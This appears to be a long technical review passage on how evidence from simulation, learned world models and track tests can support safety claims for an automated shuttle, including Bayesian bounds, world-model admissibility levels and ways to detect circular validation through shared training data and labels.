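Zhao, Strigini and colleagues acknowledge that a bad simulator can pass the test when failures are rare. If neither sample contains a failure, the estimates agree perfectly, whatever the simulator has missed. They also want a future version to penalize missed hazards more than false alarms, and to combine the comparison with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

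Their paper also questions whether selected scenarios always find more faults than random driving. Suppose a fault makes the shuttle fail in 1% of encounters at dusk and nowhere else, and the developer divides 1,000 tests equally among ten conditions. The 100 dusk tests have a 63% chance of exposing the fault. If dusk makes up 1% of service, 1,000 random tests would include about ten dusk encounters and have a 10% chance of exposing it. If dusk makes up half of service, they would include about 500 and have a 99% chance. Finding more faults also does not always make a vehicle much safer, because some faults would cause a failure only once in thousands of years.

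### Simulation as a prior belief

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before the physical tests, and update it with the results. Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019), in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, applied this to a prototype that protects pedestrians and cyclists. They re-ran real German crashes in simulation and counted how many the system avoided (*a*) and did not avoid (*b*). These counts became the prior. If the prototype then avoids *s* of *n* collisions on a track, the updated estimate is approximately

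(*a* + *ws*)/(*a* + *b* + *wn*),

where *w* is the number of simulations that one track test is worth.

Pooling simulated and track results is simple, but a developer can run enough simulations to outweigh the track results. Suppose the system avoids a collision in 9,900 of 10,000 simulations but in only five of ten track tests. Even if each track test counts as ten simulations, the pooled estimate is that the system avoids 98.5% of collisions. Most engineers would conclude from five track collisions that the simulator was wrong. The developer therefore has to limit the total weight of the simulations, however many there are.

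Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less than a complete prior. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than a target *ε*. Simulation can contribute to that confidence, along with evidence about the design. The method then searches all priors that fit the statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim. After *n* physical tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit *p* is at least

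*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Suppose the shuttle's developer is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, and must show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 1,000. The formula requires about 755 physical encounters without a failure, whereas the rule of three would require 3,000. If the prior confidence is only 50%, the formula requires about 2,970. If it is 95%, the formula requires none, so any dispute would be about whether the prior confidence, *θ*, is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on history, such as how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved as safe as expected.

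*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the method to evidence from a different setting. In its example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in one setting replace about 120 in another. Further scenarios in the first setting add less and less, because the assessor is only 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in the second. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues suggest similar reasoning for simulators. An assessor who was 95% confident that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one could include simulated results in the calculation, but would still need physical evidence to justify that confidence.

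### Whether the numbers are spurious

Many engineers distrust such calculations because nobody can show that encounters are independent or that a prior confidence is 90% and not 70%. Yet the result may have three decimal places, which can make it look more reliable than admitting that we don't know. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a deliberately cautious assessment can go wrong. It considers a safety monitor whose log records each failure but not whether the monitor missed a danger or intervened needlessly. In one example, an assessor who ignores this distinction asks for only about a thousandth of the failure-free evidence needed to restore confidence after a single failure.

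Salako and Muhammad also examine what happens when independence is in doubt. Their most cautious estimate of confidence then rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls, because a very long run of successes may only mean that easy conditions persisted. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce road testing and finds a gap or another serious weakness in every one. It concludes that none can fully replace road testing.

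Defenders of the calculations reply that a decision made without numbers relies on the same assumptions. For the release described earlier, with a million simulated passes and forty successful track tests, the two-term bound allows a missed-failure rate of up to about 9%. The developer may have good reasons to believe the true rate is far lower, but the calculation shows that the release has to be justified by those reasons rather than by the million simulations.

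The defenders seem right about bounds of this kind, which show how little can be concluded from the data, but the critics have a better case against a single predicted failure rate, because people soon forget the assumptions behind it. A developer can make that less likely by reporting how the claim changes with the assumptions. With a prior confidence of 90%, the shuttle's 755 encounters support a failure rate below one in 1,000, but with 50% they support only a rate below about one in 250. If the operator would not run the shuttle at one in 250, the developer needs more track tests or a much better argument for the 90%.

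## Accepting learned simulators as test environments

The shuttle's developer could replace its hand-built street and camera model with a learned simulator. The images usually look more realistic, and nobody has to draw the street. But the developer still needs matched pairs, and a comparison on ordinary drives may not show how the simulator behaves when the shuttle does something unusual.

Most learned simulators are one of two types. Neural reconstruction rebuilds one recorded scene and renders it from new viewpoints. A generative world model learns how scenes change by training on thousands of hours of driving, then generates new sensor data from past data and the vehicle's actions.

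### Reconstructing a recorded street

A neural radiance field is a network that gives a colour and a density for every point in a scene. Gaussian splatting uses a very large number of soft-edged ellipsoids instead, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. Both methods colour a pixel by adding up what lies along its line of sight, from front to back:

*C* = Σ *cᵢ* *αᵢ* Π(1 − *αⱼ*),

where *cᵢ* and *αᵢ* are the colour and opacity of item *i*, and the product runs over all the items *j* in front of it. Software adjusts these values until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

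To run the scene in closed loop, the simulator renders the camera images and the driving software chooses a path. Separate models then move the vehicle and the traffic, and the simulator renders the view from the vehicle's new position. NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim works this way. NVIDIA says it came with roughly 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each.

Reconstruction is limited to what the cameras saw. Suppose the recording vehicle passed 1 metre from the side of the parked van. When the van's front corner was 10 metres ahead, the camera could see 20 centimetres past the line of the van's side at the point where the pedestrian stood, 2 metres beyond the corner. If a new release of the driving software keeps 2 metres from the van, its camera should see 40 centimetres past that line. Later frames can fill in the pavement, but the pedestrian has moved by then, so the reconstruction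 software has to guess what the newly visible part of her looked like at that moment.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the technical report on a generative simulator, measured this decline. The researchers replayed the same simulated drives through OmniDreams and NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software, and scored the videos by Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID, for which lower is better. Near the recorded path, the two had similar scores. Further away, NuRec's score worsened rapidly, while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable.

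### Generating the next half second

OmniDreams generates images from a text prompt, recent frames, and a simple map showing the lanes and a box for each road user. NVIDIA trained it on 21,000 hours of driving. In closed loop, AlpaSim updates the map after each action, and OmniDreams generates a short batch of frames to match.

In NVIDIA's closed-loop tests, the driving software could change its plan only once per batch, every 0.533 seconds. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 4.4 metres in that time, eleven times the developer's allowance of 0.4 metres. The images are also 1,280 pixels wide, so the visible strip of the pedestrian would shrink from 19 pixels to about 13.

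Errors can also accumulate, because each batch builds on earlier generated frames. In 20-second runs, the FVD of OmniDreams rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. With an earlier training method, it rose from 109.3 to 409.2. For a single encounter, the developer can limit this by starting the simulation a few seconds before the pedestrian appears.

Generation also takes a lot of computing power. NVIDIA reports 105 frames per second for each of four cameras on 16 of its data-centre processors. At that speed, generating a million ten-second encounters at 30 frames per second would take about 33 days.

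### The action-coverage gap

A world model learns from recordings the probability *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*) of the next observation *o*′, given the current observation *o* and an action *a*. In most recordings, a human driver chose the action. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, 2026) argue that the model is therefore reliable only for actions that drivers took in similar situations. If the system under test acts differently, the model has to extrapolate, a problem they call the action-coverage gap. Statisticians meet the same problem when they use records of one doctor's decisions to judge another's, because the records help only where both doctors would sometimes choose the same treatment.

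Suppose that in nearly every recorded encounter beside a parked van, the driver braked early and the pedestrian stepped back unharmed. The shuttle brakes 0.3 seconds later than those drivers did. The model has hardly any examples of a pedestrian that close to a moving vehicle, so it may generate one who steps back in time, as almost everyone in the recordings did. If it does, the developer will be falsely confident about the encounters that most need testing.

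How much this matters depends on what the network controls. With OmniDreams, AlpaSim calculates the shuttle's motion and the positions of the boxes, so an unusual action can distort the images but cannot directly change the stopping distance. If the vehicle's motion exists only in the generated video, the network can also get the stopping distance wrong.

### What developers claim

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive environments, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the vehicle's actions or the scene's layout, and can change the weather with a written instruction. Waymo shows simulated encounters with a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant, and says the model stays realistic on routes where reconstructions fail. These demonstrations concern visual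 quality and control, and the announcement gives no figures comparing simulated test results with physical ones.

Wayve's claim for its GAIA-3 model goes further, because it is about how well simulation matches the physical world. In December 2025, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that early studies had found simulated results that closely match real driving, and that the share of synthetic tests Wayve had to reject had fallen fivefold. The claim is hard to use in a safety case without knowing how many drives Wayve compared and how large the differences were. According to EVMagz, Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a British government-funded project to find out whether models like GAIA-3 are suitable for formal safety evaluation.

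NVIDIA's Halos framework relies mainly on altered recordings. Topan and colleagues describe changing the vehicle's speed, shifting another road user's timing or inserting a vehicle that blocks the view, then rendering the result with NuRec. Another NVIDIA model, Cosmos Transfer, can add rain, snow or smoke. Topan and colleagues want developers to track the simulator's realism gap separately for each safety claim and to keep measuring it as the simulator and the driving software change. This is sound advice, but the document contains no measured gap that the shuttle's developer could use.

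NVIDIA reports that AlpaSim reduced the variance of real-world measurements by up to 83% in the study of 138 paired drives described earlier. This is evidence that AlpaSim's results correspond to real-world results for ordinary driving near a recorded path.

The evidence for OmniDreams is weaker. Its researchers ran four driving systems through 501 scenes, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams. Both simulators ranked the systems in the same order by their rate of collisions and road departures, and the report calls OmniDreams a "faithful proxy" for the real world. But the researchers compared it with another learned simulator. Three of the four systems were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so one would expect them to rank in that order, and the fourth was built from OmniDreams. The researchers also counted an incident only if the vehicle was within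 4 metres of its recorded path, which is where NuRec works best. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well either simulator predicts a collision after the vehicle has moved far from that path.

### The admissibility ladder

In July 2026 Oefinger and colleagues proposed five levels of evidence, L0 to L4, for generative world models used as test environments. A model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next.

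| Level | What the developer may claim | Evidence required | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Nothing about test results | Scores for visual quality and smooth motion | The generated street looks like the recorded one |
| L1: action-robust | The simulated world responds to the system's actions | Different actions produce correspondingly different outcomes | The van approaches more slowly when the shuttle brakes |
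| L2: envelope-declared | Results are valid under stated conditions and for a stated time | A declared range of training conditions, a time limit, and software that detects and refuses inputs outside that range | A simulator trained on daytime drives refuses to run at dusk |
| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the system failed | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for separating the two causes | Engineers can tell a late stop from a pedestrian who vanished for three frames |
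| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality, within the stated conditions | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes | Matched pairs from the track |

L2 resembles the validation domain of a conventional toolchain, but its boundary depends on the training data, so engineers can't read it from a specification. The ladder also requires the simulator to detect when a test crosses that boundary. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general method for this exists yet, and that the real failure data needed for L3 are scarce.

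The top level seems too lenient for a pass/fail claim because it requires only a correlation. A constant error in clearance does not lower the correlation, and the level sets no limit on such an error. The order of the levels is also debatable, as their inventors accept. If 300 well-chosen matched pairs supported the shuttle's claim, it would be odd to ignore them because the simulator could not detect dusk, as long as someone made sure it was not used at dusk.

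### Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two openly available driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips from the nuScenes dataset, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as a left curve or coming to a stop. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video. A separate network then estimated the vehicle's manoeuvre and path from the video.

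| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD adjusted to respond more to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

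Vista produced the better-looking video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A developer who chose by visual quality would have picked the less suitable model for a closed-loop test. Both models clear L1 because they followed commands much more often than chance. However, Epona still showed the wrong manoeuvre in almost half of its videos.

Neither Epona nor Vista would be accurate enough for the shuttle, which takes about 2.2 seconds to react and stop. Over that time, the average path error would be roughly 1.2 metres for Epona and 2.3 metres for Vista. Both models were also poor at simulating starting and stopping, and the claim about the shuttle concerns stopping. The 1.8-metre limit is half the width of an American traffic lane, which is reasonable for staying in lane but more than four times the shuttle's allowance.

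On real videos, the estimating network misplaced the path by 0.77 metres on average, so the experiment could not have confirmed an error below 0.4 metres in any model. The researchers used existing Vista videos but generated the Epona ones themselves. Because they tested only two models, their results show that visual quality and how closely a model follows commands can diverge, but not how often this happens.

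The OmniDreams report contains a similar warning. A faster method of producing the final images worsened FVD, a video quality score, from 24.8 to 45.4, yet a vehicle detector's score on those images fell only from 0.400 to 0.376.

### Correlation with physical tests

Few developers have published comparisons of a driving world model with physical tests. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese electronics and car maker, reports one from November. Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving software in the world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked in the same order in both for dangerous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because a higher score was better in one test and worse in the other.

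Late braking is close to the shuttle's problem, so this is the most relevant driving result so far. But with only six versions, the 95% ranges for the strength of the two correlations are wide, at about 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98. Xiaomi concludes that its simulator can evaluate driving software. The data support using it to choose between versions, but Xiaomi doesn't report how often the two tests agreed on an individual encounter.

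Researchers who work with robot arms have made more comparisons, because a failed grasp harms nobody. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026) and *ViTacWorld* (2026) tested generative models, while *DREAM* (2026) tested reconstructed scenes.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six control systems, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
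| *ProWorld* | Three systems on four tasks | 0.95 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 physical and 50 simulated runs per system | 0.88 |
| *ViTacWorld* | Three versions of one system on four tasks, 50 matched pairs for each combination | 0.86 |
| *DREAM* | Three types of system on two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |

The highest figure among the generative models comes from an easier test, in which the model received actions the control systems had already chosen, so the systems never had to react to generated images. GPT-5 then judged from the videos whether each task had succeeded. In *ProWorld*, by contrast, the control system responded to the generated images and the robot's predicted joint positions throughout the task.

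Simulated and physical success rates in *ViTacWorld* were strongly correlated, but they differed by 12 percentage points on average, and by 26 for one version at peeling cucumbers. *ViTacWorld* concludes that the model can compare versions but has not been shown to predict exact success rates or the outcome of single trials. A 12-point error may be tolerable when testing a robot that fails a third of the time, but a simulator with that error would be useless for testing a shuttle that should fail less than once in 10,000 encounters.

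Learned simulators can underestimate or overestimate success. *ViTacWorld* underestimated it by 9 points on average, and the reconstructions in *DREAM* did too. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, although that study had only five physical runs for each task and system. When models overestimate success, a common cause is that they show the robot succeeding after a failed grasp. *DreamTrue* (2026) found this in existing models, mainly where the true success rate was low. Extra training on the consequences of different actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a physical robot.

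This problem in robotics is similar to that of the simulated pedestrian who always steps back. *ProWorld* addresses it by keeping failed actions in the training data. A car maker can't record thousands of struck pedestrians the way a robotics laboratory can record thousands of dropped objects.

### Deciding which generated tests count

A generative simulator may also fail to produce the test that engineers requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the tests requested, the tests the simulator produced, and the tests that are valid. Suppose the shuttle's developer requests 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian stepping out 12 metres ahead. If the pedestrian is missing from 100 of them, and in another 200 she appears at the wrong distance or her coat changes as she crosses, the developer can use only the remaining 700 as evidence.

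The developer has to write the rules for rejecting a test before seeing its result. If engineers look for simulator glitches only after a collision, they will discard some real failures along with the false alarms and keep every pass that a glitch caused. A falling rejection rate, such as the one Wayve reports, is hard to interpret without the rules, because the simulator could have improved or the checks could have become less strict.

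### Real data and errors without a bound

Supporters of learned simulators argue that they narrow the gap because they start from real streets, light and behaviour, and improve as a fleet collects more data. The results support this for reconstruction near the recorded path, where engineers can also compare each rendered image with the photograph it should match. But as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, using real-world content does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests reach the same verdicts.

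Generative models also depend less on real data than the argument suggests. Because real recordings contain few crashes, Xiaomi supplemented its training data with collisions and other extreme events from conventional simulators, including CARLA, and with hazards from video generators. Its model may therefore have learned what collisions look like partly from the kind of engineered simulator it is supposed to improve on.

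Critics reply that nobody can bound the errors of a learned model. If engineers know that a simulated brake is 5% too strong, they can calculate the effect on stopping distance at any speed on the same surface. They have no such formula for a network that draws pedestrians, and its error at dusk may be unrelated to its error at noon. Oefinger and colleagues even call the gap between a generative model and reality "immeasurable", because no recording exists of the futures it generates.

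That claim is too strong. The developer can stage the encounter on a track, give the model the first second of the recording and the shuttle's measured path, and compare when the detector finds the dummy in the generated and real images. It can also stage rare actions, such as braking late and hard, because a dummy cannot be hurt. For a reconstruction, engineers can record one drive a metre from the van and another at two metres, rebuild the scene from the first, and check the rendered images against the second. These tests measure the error in the staged conditions, but the critics are right that applying the results to other conditions is harder than with a brake model.

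Errors in engineered models can also be hard to bound, as with the radar model that was 30 decibels too weak. For the shuttle's narrow claim, a reconstructed street with a conventional vehicle model looks defensible if the shuttle stays within the range of paths that engineers have checked. For now, a generative model is better suited to finding encounters worth staging. If the developer uses one for pass/fail decisions, the developer should repeat the matched-pair comparisons after every retraining.

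## Detecting and breaking circular validation

Developers often train a learned simulator on the same recordings as the driving software it tests, so both can miss the same things. If a shuttle's detector overlooks people in dark coats and the simulator leaves them out of its scenes, the shuttle passes the test even though it would hit those pedestrians on the road.

Validation is circular when the claim that a simulator represents reality for the property in question depends on the correctness of the models whose safety the simulation is used to show, or on something that shares their errors. An engineer can look for circularity one fault at a time. For example, they can suppose that the detector misses people in dark coats and ask whether the evidence for the simulator would then look any different. If it would look the same, the evidence is circular for that fault, though it may still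 be sound for others, such as weak brakes.

Oefinger and colleagues explain why circular validation is harder to avoid with learned simulators. Established methods depend on engineers having an independent ground truth to compare the simulator with, but a generative simulator is itself an unverified product of training. Only the top level of the paper's admissibility ladder rests on external evidence.

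### The same recordings

A simulated pedestrian who always steps back is more dangerous if the driving software learned from the same recordings as the pedestrian model. The software may learn to brake late because late braking never had consequences in those recordings. Late braking then looks safe in the simulator because the pedestrian steps back there too.

Testing a system in places where it was trained can also inflate its results. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recorded drives, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained three driving systems on the original training set and again on a set from separate areas. On scenes that neither version had seen, the original versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher out of 100. The difference was 1.5 points for a system without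 sensors, which cannot recognize a place. For one system, the original version led by 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot and by 0.7 points elsewhere.

It is unclear whether training on a street also inflates a system's score in a reconstruction of that street. Poh and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing Pittsburgh from the training data did not lower one system's score on re-rendered scenes. When they repeated the removal with two other systems on recorded scenes, the Pittsburgh scores fell by about 11 points. For a shuttle on a fixed route, the advantage of having trained on that route is partly legitimate, since the shuttle will drive there every day. The inflated score becomes misleading when the developer claims that the shuttle is equally safe on a new street, or when someone moves a kerb on the route.

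### Labels that miss the same people

To rebuild a recorded street in simulation, a developer needs every pedestrian's position. These positions often come from an automatic labeller, which is itself a perception network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that poor labels, including algorithm-generated ones, can make an evaluation overestimate or underestimate a network's performance. The direction of the error depends on which objects the labels miss.

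Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 pedestrians and the shuttle's detector misses 100 of them, a true miss rate of 1.0%. The labeller also misses 100, so those people never enter the simulation. The simulator is otherwise perfect.

| | Independent misses | 80 misses coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the simulation | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pedestrians whom both networks miss | 1 | 80 |
| Detector misses that the simulation can show | 99 | 20 |
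| Simulated miss rate | 1.0% | 0.2% |

If the labeller's misses coincide with the detector's, the simulation understates the miss rate fivefold, and running every scene a thousand times would not change that. The labeller is equally accurate in both columns. For this purpose, its independence from the detector can matter more than its accuracy. A worse labeller that missed 300 people independently would share only about three misses with the detector, leaving 97 detector misses among 9,700 labelled pedestrians, so the measured miss rate would again be 1.0%.

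### Networks that judge realism or safety

Some developers score the realism of simulated images with a network that shares the detector's backbone, the part that turns pixels into features. If the backbone barely responds to people in dark coats, a simulated street without them produces much the same features as a real street with them, so the score stays high.

A developer can also tune an image generator to make the tested system give the same output on synthetic and real images. Safaei and colleagues did this for a network that marks the drivable area. Agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.44 out of 1, while the images' structural similarity to their targets fell from 0.59 to 0.53. A generator tuned for a different network reached the highest agreement, 0.58, but the researchers classed its images as failures. Images that look poor may still work for testing one release of a detector, but there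 is no reason to expect them to suit the next. Safaei and colleagues say that a safety verdict needs a separate assessment that does not rely on measures specific to the tested system.

A learned model can also judge whether a system passes or fails. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company's driving software, simulator and "Critic", which evaluates the driving, all build on one foundation model. The Critic flags poor driving, engineers generate better alternatives for training, and the Critic then verifies the fixes in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that without a robust Critic the software risks "grading its own homework".

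The three models come from one foundation model but do not necessarily share errors, because Waymo adapts a separate large model to each task. Waymo also has an onboard layer that checks planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws. It calls this layer independent, but the 2025 article lists signals for validating paths among the foundation model's outputs. The strongest outside check is the fleet's crash record, because it does not depend on the Critic detecting a crash, but that record accumulates only after release.

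A judge that isn't a neural network can still share an error. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) describes a numerical fault in NAVSIM, which does not penalize some failures if its reference drive also fails. The fault made the reference fail, so the tested systems got undeserved credit and were ranked incorrectly. For the shuttle, a formula that calculates clearance from the simulated positions is safer than a learned judge.

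### Reuse that does no harm

Engineers can legitimately use the system under test to check the simulator when the reference is a physical measurement. For example, they can run a shuttle's detector on matched real and synthetic images of a dummy whose position they have measured. The detector's faults do not invalidate this comparison, because a good simulator's images should cause the same errors as the real ones.

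The robotaxi developer Waabi compares simulated drives with paired real ones and reports a "realism score" of 99.7%, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). This comparison avoids circular validation because the real drive is the reference. But Waabi devised the score itself, and a high average could hide the few encounters in which the simulated and real drives lead to different verdicts.

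The same track test would become circular if the dummy's position came from the shuttle's own log. If the detector missed the dummy, the log would not contain it, and a simulation rebuilt from the log would show an empty street. The same problem arises with events from service, where a developer who replays only those in which the shuttle recorded a pedestrian will never replay the people the detector missed.

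### Whether several simulators help

If two simulators from different companies both show a collision, a fault in one of them is less likely to be the cause. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested this idea with "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators that run the same tests. They used three lane-keeping networks, each in two versions. In four of the six cases, the combined failure probability correlated better with the reference than either simulator's did. The combined correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, and in one case the combination did worse than both simulators.

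The reference was a third simulator, a digital twin of a 1:16-scale model car. The result therefore shows that two simulators can help predict a third, but provides little evidence about a full-size vehicle. The method also multiplies the two failure probabilities, so it reports a failure only when both simulators do. This reduces false alarms but increases false confidence. If each simulator independently reproduces 60 of the shuttle's 100 real failures, both reproduce only 36, while at least one reproduces 84. A safety case should count a failure in either simulator until somebody has explained it.

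In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) introduced MultiSim, which runs each new test in two simulators during the search for failures. They counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in a simulator left out of the search, so again there was no physical test. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator. The researchers had trained the lane-keeping networks on images from the same three simulators.

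The results depended heavily on the choice of simulators. BeamNG and Donkey together reached 99% for one network but only about 25% for another, for which BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%. The 99% is also not fully independent, because it was checked against Udacity, which uses the same game engine and type of physics as Donkey.

Disagreement between simulators is more informative than agreement, because at least one simulator must be wrong. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested one pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators and recommended using several in future. Biagiola and colleagues describe the agreement between its two sets of results as low. The shuttle's developer could start track testing with the encounters on which two simulators disagree. A few track tests are still necessary where they agree, because both simulators may omit the same thing, such as raindrops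 on the lens, and so give the same wrong result for a wet street.

### Remedies in order of strength

| Remedy | Cost for the shuttle's developer | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent physical measurement | Track time, a dummy and separate instruments | Covers only the staged conditions |
| Recordings withheld from the developers of both the simulator and the driving software | An outside party to make and keep them | Every reported result gives developers something to tune to |
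| Different sensors or human labels for the ground truth | Kerbside cameras, or weeks of annotation | People and sensors also miss half-hidden pedestrians |
| Different model families | A second network to train and maintain | The same hard cases can defeat both |
| Planted faults that the simulator must reveal | A few days of engineering | Reveals only the kinds of fault that somebody planted |

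Physical measurement comes first because it shares almost nothing with the models. For example, a laser rangefinder can measure the gap between bumper and dummy without any training data.

Withheld recordings should come from different places as well as different days. Poh and colleagues' revised split of NAVSIM shows this is practical. It cuts the share of overlapping test scenes from 89.6% to 0.2% and keeps all four cities in every set. Test conditions can be withheld too. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a learned controller that appeared highly reliable under its training conditions, but only 16.9% of 1,152 simulated trials were acceptable under a protocol designed independently of the training. The new trials varied road friction, weather and the car's starting state, so some of the drop reflects harder conditions.

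A different sensor can label objects that the sensor under test sees poorly. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) describes improving the labels of distant vehicles in wide-angle images by transferring detections from a zoom camera. A camera across the street could see the pedestrian while the van still hides her from the shuttle.

Human labels are less reliable than the name "ground truth" suggests. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four public datasets. The original labels omitted 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, a set of street images, and 41.5% in KITTI, though the KITTI figure includes areas that its makers had deliberately left unlabelled. Even the new labels, with at least 11 opinions on the class of each object, omitted 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI. Most of the objects missing from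 the original labels were small, half-hidden or crowded. Annotators also tended to confirm a class already proposed, although this effect was weak or absent in KITTI. People who only correct a machine's labels may therefore repeat its errors, so some annotators should start from images with no labels.

Checking one set of labels against another source can expose errors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. In another dataset, comparing human labels with lidar-based detections revealed an unlabelled motorcycle close to the vehicle, which an internal audit had missed.

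The developer can detect the fivefold error without relabelling everything. Suppose a kerbside camera independently finds 1,000 pedestrians. The simulation predicts that the detector will miss two of them, but at the true rate it would miss about ten. Rejecting the simulator at six or more misses would catch the error about 93% of the time and wrongly reject an accurate simulator less than 2% of the time.

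Using different model families reduces shared errors but doesn't make the errors independent. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians are half hidden, and two unrelated networks each miss 80 of those and 20 of the others. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both networks will miss about 13 of the same people, because half-hidden people are hard for any network to detect. The simulated miss rate would be 0.88%, which is much closer to the true 1.0% than 0.2% is.

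Combining several detectors into one labeller has a similar limit. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) defines coverage as the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and points out that no voting scheme can correct an error that all the detectors share. If all the detectors miss the same 80 of 10,000 pedestrians, coverage is at most 99.2%.

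To plant a fault, engineers damage the tested system and check whether the simulation reveals it. They could delay the shuttle's detections by 0.05 seconds, which should reduce the simulated clearance by 0.42 metres. Or they could make the detector ignore everybody who is half hidden. If the simulated miss rate hardly changes, the scenes contain too few such people. But in the label example, the simulation still contains 420 of the 500 half-hidden pedestrians, so the planted fault would show up clearly and the absence of the other 80 could go unnoticed.

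### Whether full independence is attainable

Critics of these remedies can argue that nothing is fully independent. Networks from rival companies may start training on the same public images, engineers learn from the same papers, and darkness hides a pedestrian from both human annotators and cameras. Separate models also cost money, and a simulator that shares nothing with the driving software may be less accurate than one built on the same foundation model as that software.

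The premise is true, but the argument for the shuttle needs less than full independence. It needs one check that would fail if a particular shared error existed. The developer can also assume the worst about the overlap. Every pedestrian whom the detector misses is either in the simulation, where the miss shows, or among those the labeller missed, so

real misses ≤ misses in simulation + pedestrians missing from the labels.

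With the shared errors above, this gives 20 + 100 = 120 misses, or 1.2%, which is above the true 1.0%. The bound holds whether or not the two networks' errors are independent, but someone must measure the labeller's miss rate by other means. It also shows when labels are too poor to support a claim. If 3.8% of the relevant pedestrians were missing, as with objects in the relabelled Cityscapes images, no simulation built from those labels could support a miss rate below 3.8% without further evidence.

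### Questions about data lineage

Data lineage is the record of where each recording, label and model came from and what the developer used it for. Lambertenghi and colleagues separate the real-world information that goes into building a simulator from the evidence used to evaluate it. An assessor can start by asking for a list of each and checking for items that appear on both.

| Question | Answer that calls for more evidence |
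|---|---|
| Which recordings trained the driving software, the simulator, the labeller and the judge? | The same drives, or drives along the same streets |
| Which existing network did each model start from? | One foundation model or backbone for several of them |
| Who or what located the pedestrians in the simulated scenes? | A relative of the tested detector, or people who only corrected its output |
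| How many pedestrians do the labels miss, and who measured this? | Nobody has measured it, or the labeller's own developer did |
| Did anyone tune the simulator on the tested system's outputs? | Yes, and nobody has since compared it with new physical data |
| Where did the true positions in the track tests come from? | The shuttle's own sensors |
| Which result would have shown that the simulator was wrong? | None that anyone can name |

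If a supplier refuses to disclose its training data, the assessor can ask for the date and location of each recording, which is enough to find overlaps without seeing the images. If the supplier also refuses that, the assessor should assume the recordings overlap and ask for more track tests.
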